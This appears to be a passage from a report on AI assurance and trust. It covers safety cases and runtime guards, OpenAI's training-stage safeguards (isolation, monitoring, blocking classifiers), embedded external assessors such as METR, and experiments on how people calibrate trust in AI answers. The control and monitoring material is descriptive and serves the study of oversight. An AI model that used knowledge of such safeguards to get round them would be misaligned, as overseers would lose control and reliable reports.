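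Guards also need a definition of danger that they can apply. No list of phrases will catch "Dad has gone grey and won't get up". Recognising that as an emergency takes something like another language model, which may fail in the same cases as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the problem with the example of a self-driving car, whose guard cannot prevent a collision unless it can perceive other vehicles. They suggest layers of protection in which a guard that relies on machine learning has simpler guards of its own.

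The two approaches overlap. Burton and Herd expect most realistic applications to need monitoring and plausibility checks around the network, and Bloomfield and Rushby also consider narrowing the conditions of use. They differ over how much the final argument may rely on the network itself working correctly. Where a simple program can recognise the danger, guarding seems the better choice because the evidence for the guard can remain valid when the model changes, though its catch rate needs checking against the new model's mistakes. Where no simple program can do this, developers have to rely more on claims about the network, and restricting its task is the most reliable way to reduce how much they have to claim.

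Burton and Herd and the National Academies committee also disagree about timing. Burton and Herd rely on observation after release to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, and wants regulators to move away from investigating safety after accidents. It notes that learned systems in medical imaging commonly advise a doctor who remains responsible for the patient. It finds this arrangement generally inconsistent with the approach to safety-critical systems, where assurance should not depend on a person stepping in.

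Some of the most relevant evidence about a system comes only from use, so the committee's position is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic if it means that all the evidence must exist before anyone uses the system. But the word "broad" allows for limited trials. The committee describes "sandboxes", in which developers can test a system under a regulator's supervision, and proposes advance review similar to ethics review of experiments on people. Such a review would at least make someone decide who bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. The committee also finds that existing government guidance on AI cannot by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems.

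### Safety cases at AI companies

OpenAI now wants safety cases for training as well as for release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". In terms of the clinics' example, evidence about the last model may not hold for the next one.

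The guidelines, as described in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), also recommend that several senior managers review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take it seriously, but they and the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model.

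OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's protections at each stage of a model's life. The company combines training the model to behave as intended (alignment) with restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that each review covers the safeguards as well as the model, and that the company does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

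This resembles the layered protection that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but the balance between the layers changes as a model gets closer to public release. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, which require little understanding of the model. Staff and customers need a model that can reach the internet, files and other software, so OpenAI has to relax the isolation. After release, the safety argument depends more on alignment and on classifiers that detect misuse, most of which are themselves learned systems. The argument therefore depends most on the network's own behaviour when the most people are using it.

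### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders cannot judge a safety case if they see only its conclusion. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company does not simply release the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has instead begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can mislead, and independence, so they should hold no shares in the company they assess.

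EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

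OpenAI announced a similar arrangement a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

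The limits on publication have already affected one report. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying this information could help other developers move faster. The agreement still let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

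A reader of such an assessment sees the main claim and a description of the supporting evidence that was left out. The reader has to take METR's word for the rest, much as a physicist takes a mathematician's word for a proof. That is reasonable if METR is competent and independent, but other experts have less chance to find a mistake. The risk of missing one is greater here than with a proof because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

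Access allowed the assessors to disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk.

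## When people trust AI, and when they should

Anthropic removed some of METR's evidence before publication, so readers have to decide whether to believe METR's conclusions, just as the doctor has to decide whether to believe the classifier's score. People speak of "trust" in both cases, but a classifier can only be wrong, while METR's staff could also lie or cut corners, and would then owe their readers an explanation.

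### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed, and many others have adopted this distinction. Von Eschenbach (2021) writes in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that a customer may simply rely on a barista to get the order right, but that trusting a broker with money involves more. Suppose the broker knows that a client cares about the climate, but invests the client's savings in coal plants and earns a good return. The client could still feel betrayed, because trust concerns how and why someone does a job as well as the result.

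Some philosophers use "trust" more broadly. C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that means no longer questioning something, as a climber can stop questioning a rope. Engineers and psychologists also speak of trust in machines, usually without implying that a machine could betray anyone.

Trust is an attitude a person has towards something, and trustworthiness is a property of that thing, so either can exist without the other. A doctor may believe a bad classifier or ignore a good one. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes both mistakes as a mismatch between how people act towards a system and how trustworthy it is.

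In a 2004 paper on automation, John Lee and Katrina See described trust as calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They also wanted trust to vary with the machine's performance. The Heidelberg classifier, for example, missed far more melanomas on close-ups than on dermatoscope images. A doctor who trusts it equally on both trusts it too much on close-ups or too little on dermatoscope images.

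In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues added the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to test this is to ask whether the trust would fall if the system became worse. Suppose one doctor trusts the classifier because she reads its trial results every year, and her colleague trusts it because the software looks professional. The classifier may deserve their confidence, but only the first doctor's trust is warranted, since the software would look just as professional if it missed half of all melanomas.

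Someone who trusts an AI system on the basis of a trial could still be mistaken, because the trial may be badly run or out of date. *Caveat usor: Trust and Epistemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023) therefore argues that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well its makers designed it.

### Who can answer for an opaque system?

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque systems cause a problem for science that no amount of reliability would solve. Social epistemology is the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another. The argument has four steps:

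1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust someone who can answer for the work.
3. An AI system cannot answer for its work, because it is not a responsible agent.
4. If the system is opaque, nobody else can fully answer for it either, because nobody knows everything that matters about how it reaches its results.

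Koskinen defends the second step by pointing out that colleagues could invent data, copy someone else's work or be careless. They also make value judgements, such as deciding how much evidence is enough when a false alarm and a missed case do different kinds of harm. Peer review and record-keeping reduce the need for trust but cannot remove it, because scientists then have to trust the reviewers and record-keepers.

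People who do not understand how a bridge works can still trust its engineers and builders, and an astronomer can likewise trust the people who designed a telescope's detector. The designers of an opaque classifier, however, do not fully understand it themselves. A scientist would probably notice if the classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake, and could not ask anyone who had followed the whole process.

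Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, disputes the fourth step. Koskinen assumes that people can take full responsibility for a system only if they fully understand how it works. Peters thinks they need only be able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Parents often do not know why their three-year-old does what he does, and his brain is more complex than any AI system, yet they usually have to answer for the damage he causes.

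This example shows that people can be liable for something they do not understand, but not that they can vouch for it. Parents may have to pay for a window their son broke, but that gives the neighbours no reason to believe what he tells them. Koskinen makes a similar distinction in her reply, which Peters quotes. She accepts that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for opaque tools, but denies that they can take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them.

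Peters has a stronger argument about scientists themselves. Researchers do not know everything that influences their own judgements. If full understanding were necessary, nobody could answer for a human researcher's conclusions either, and scientists could not trust one another.

Koskinen had anticipated this comparison. She replies that scientists ask colleagues for a public justification that others can examine, not a report of everything they thought. The justification need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. With an opaque system, scientists may get nothing better than a rough analysis, made afterwards, of how it reached its result.

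*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and supports her diagnosis by pointing to plaques in a particular region, describing her training and citing her past accuracy. Peters argues that an explanation tool could in principle provide the same three kinds of support for a classifier. Developers could check the explanation by comparing several explanation methods, or by covering the highlighted region and seeing whether the classifier's performance drops.

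The comparison holds for training and past accuracy. It is weaker for the plaques, because a second radiologist can look at them and dispute the diagnosis on medical grounds. A highlighted region shows at most where the classifier's evidence is, and a doctor may find nothing of known medical significance there. If she does find plaques, her knowledge of the disease justifies the diagnosis, and the highlighting helped her locate them.

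Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Scientists depend on it although nobody fully understands it. Ortmann argues that they do not need to trust the system, as long as trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and shown that it is reliable for the purpose.

That seems right, and it keeps a large part of Koskinen's view. Scientists still have to trust people, but those people are the ones who tested the system, not someone who understands all of it. The testers can answer only for what they tested. Suppose a network that sorts tumours classifies borderline cases as harmless more often in older patients, although nobody decided that it should. The team can report this, and defend or correct it, only if they compared the results by age. A human pathologist who had adopted such a rule could at least be asked to explain it.

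Peters suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees. On that view, scientists can trust research that uses an opaque system to the extent that its developers and testers have reduced the uncertainty about it. Whether people can trust the system itself is still disputed. Baron holds that they can if its past performance supports that trust, while Fan holds that they can't because the system is opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

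### Trusting the people around the system

Patients seldom read test reports. Von Eschenbach therefore looks at the whole system of people, organisations and machines through which a patient encounters AI. The patient trusts the doctor, who trusts a technician, who presumably understands the software's explanations. The patient can reasonably accept the result without trusting the classifier, or even while doubting it. Von Eschenbach concludes that companies and institutions should work to deserve trust themselves, for example by submitting to ethical audits.

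This describes how most people come to depend on medicine, but it relies heavily on the assumption behind the word "presumably". If the technician trusts the manufacturer and the manufacturer trusts a heat map that hardly depends on what the network learned, nobody in the chain has good evidence. A chain of trust can pass on a justification only if somebody has one to begin with. For the skin classifier, that person is most likely whoever ran a proper trial.

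Official documents often don't make clear what people are supposed to trust. *Trustworthy AI* criticises the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group for this, because they apply the word "trust" both to the technology and to the wider system of people and organisations that use it. If a hospital uses a model, for example, a regulator could test the model to address trust in the technology and inspect the hospital to address trust in the wider system.

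Surveys suggest that many people use AI without much trust in it. Von Eschenbach cites a 2020 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which only 44% of respondents worldwide expected AI to have a positive effect, while its use kept rising. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They reported that 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least about a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

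Such figures cannot show whether people trust AI too much or too little. That depends on which system they have in mind and what they use it for, and people may act differently from how they answer a survey. Experiments can compare people's behaviour with the right answers.

### Seeing inside did not help people catch mistakes

If opacity keeps people from using a model well, they should do better with a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some saw the formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference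 in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict than those who saw an eight-feature black box. They said they were slightly more confident in the model, but they did not follow its predictions more closely.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and didn't account for how few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula had everything they needed to spot the problem, but on average they corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

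The later experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In another, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The researchers think the extra detail in the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

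Participants were members of the public, and most probably had less practice pricing apartments than a dermatologist has judging moles. A readable model also has uses that this experiment did not test, such as allowing an expert to delete a bad rule before anyone relies on it. But a clinic cannot assume that doctors will catch more errors because they can see how a model works. It may help more to have them examine the lesion before they see the score, or to warn them when a photograph is unusual.

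### What people do with "I'm not sure"

A system can also signal when people should be careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw a reply to each question from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of its eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the replies began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could search the internet.

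| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI replies | 58% | 74% |
| AI replies without doubts | 81% | 64% |
| AI replies, half with first-person doubts | 75% | 73% |
| AI replies, half with impersonal doubts | 78% | 68% |

The first-person doubts raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. The effect of the impersonal ones was smaller and could have been chance.

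The researchers placed the doubts at random, so a doubtful reply was no more likely to be wrong than a confident one. The doubts still helped, apparently by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people who had seen first-person doubts on other questions answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw any doubts. A system that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong might help more.

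The poor result for AI replies that expressed no doubt partly reflects how often this AI was wrong. Access to it raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89% when it was right, but lowered their accuracy from 65% to 33% when it was wrong. The loss is about three times the gain, so if people behaved the same way with a better system, they would benefit overall if it was right more than about 75% of the time. Many current systems would be right more often than that on questions like these. Users would still find the remaining mistakes hard to catch, because participants searched the internet themselves for only 19% of answers when they had AI replies that expressed no doubt, compared with 93% when they had no AI.

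Doubts worded in the first person also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their average from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company that wants customers to return therefore has a reason to leave this wording out, even though it made people more accurate.

Small differences in wording can also change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% when it began "I'm pretty certain it's". A developer might regard the last two phrases as equivalent. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact gap between those two phrases is uncertain.

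### The model's confidence and the user's

Language models often have some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of this information reaches users. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which chatbot users normally do not see.

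One measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities gave 75% to 78%, but the participants' estimates gave only about 60%, so the models' explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. This makes people look more overconfident in the models than they might be in everyday use, where a larger share of answers is correct.

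In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how much confidence it expressed. People gave higher estimates after longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, this extra trust is unwarranted, because the length would have raised it whether the answer was right or wrong.

The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, such as "I'm not sure" when that probability was low. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing data and did not run a new trial in which a chatbot adjusted its wording to its confidence.

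Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. They knew little about the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find the right one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could look things up, which may explain why doubt improved their answers. Telling a patient at home "I'm not sure" is most useful if the patient is also given a way to reach a nurse.

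### Are people and AI better together?

Hospitals often plan to combine a doctor's judgement with an AI system's, hoping that each will correct the other's mistakes. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on combining people with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

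This can happen, for example, if the classifier labels 90 of 100 lesions correctly and the doctor alone would label 80 correctly. Suppose she sees the classifier's answers and overrules 12 of them, 4 that were wrong and 8 that were right. Together they label 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 lesions correctly, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the classifier alone. To improve on the classifier, she would have to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

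In the pooled results, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, perhaps because those people could also better judge when to accept its advice. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Combining them also worked better for creating content, such as text, than for making decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had likewise found that the model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, but that people would have done better still by simply accepting its predictions.

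The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them involved chatbots. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a chatbot trial first reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios and what kind of care to seek. When given the full scenarios directly, the language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

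Part of the trouble was that people left out important details when they described the symptoms and did not always pick out the right suggestion from the reply. The models, including GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the trial shows that a model's own test score can be the wrong record to trust. The group of clinics that wants an assistant to answer patients' messages would need to know how often patients end up with the right care after using it.

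### When a familiar system changes

People who use a system for long enough learn where it goes wrong, and this can give them better grounds for trusting it than any published average accuracy. An update can make that knowledge obsolete. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10 of every 100 lesions, always in photographs taken in dim light. A doctor who has noticed this examines those patients carefully and catches all 10 mistakes. A new version is wrong about only 5 of every 100, all in bright photographs. If she still checks only the patients with dim photographs, she misses all 5 mistakes, and her patients are worse off than they were with the less accurate version.

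In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made a system more accurate could make the people who worked with it less accurate overall, if the update introduced mistakes where the old version had been dependable. They proposed training new versions with an extra penalty for errors on cases the previous version got right. This penalty usually lowers the new version's accuracy somewhat, but that may be worthwhile if the people who use the system are good at catching its familiar mistakes.

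People can also trust a model too little. They tend to lose trust after seeing it make a mistake, which is why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed the unusual apartments last in their first two experiments. A doctor who remembers a bad miss may keep ignoring a classifier after an update has fixed the fault.

Both doctors had good evidence for their opinions, but it was about a version they no longer use. A manufacturer could help by listing the kinds of cases where the new version answers differently from the old one, and giving results for each kind. This is easy for a skin classifier, because the developer can run both versions on the same photographs and compare the scores. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject can change in far more ways, and its developer can list only the changes someone thought to test for.
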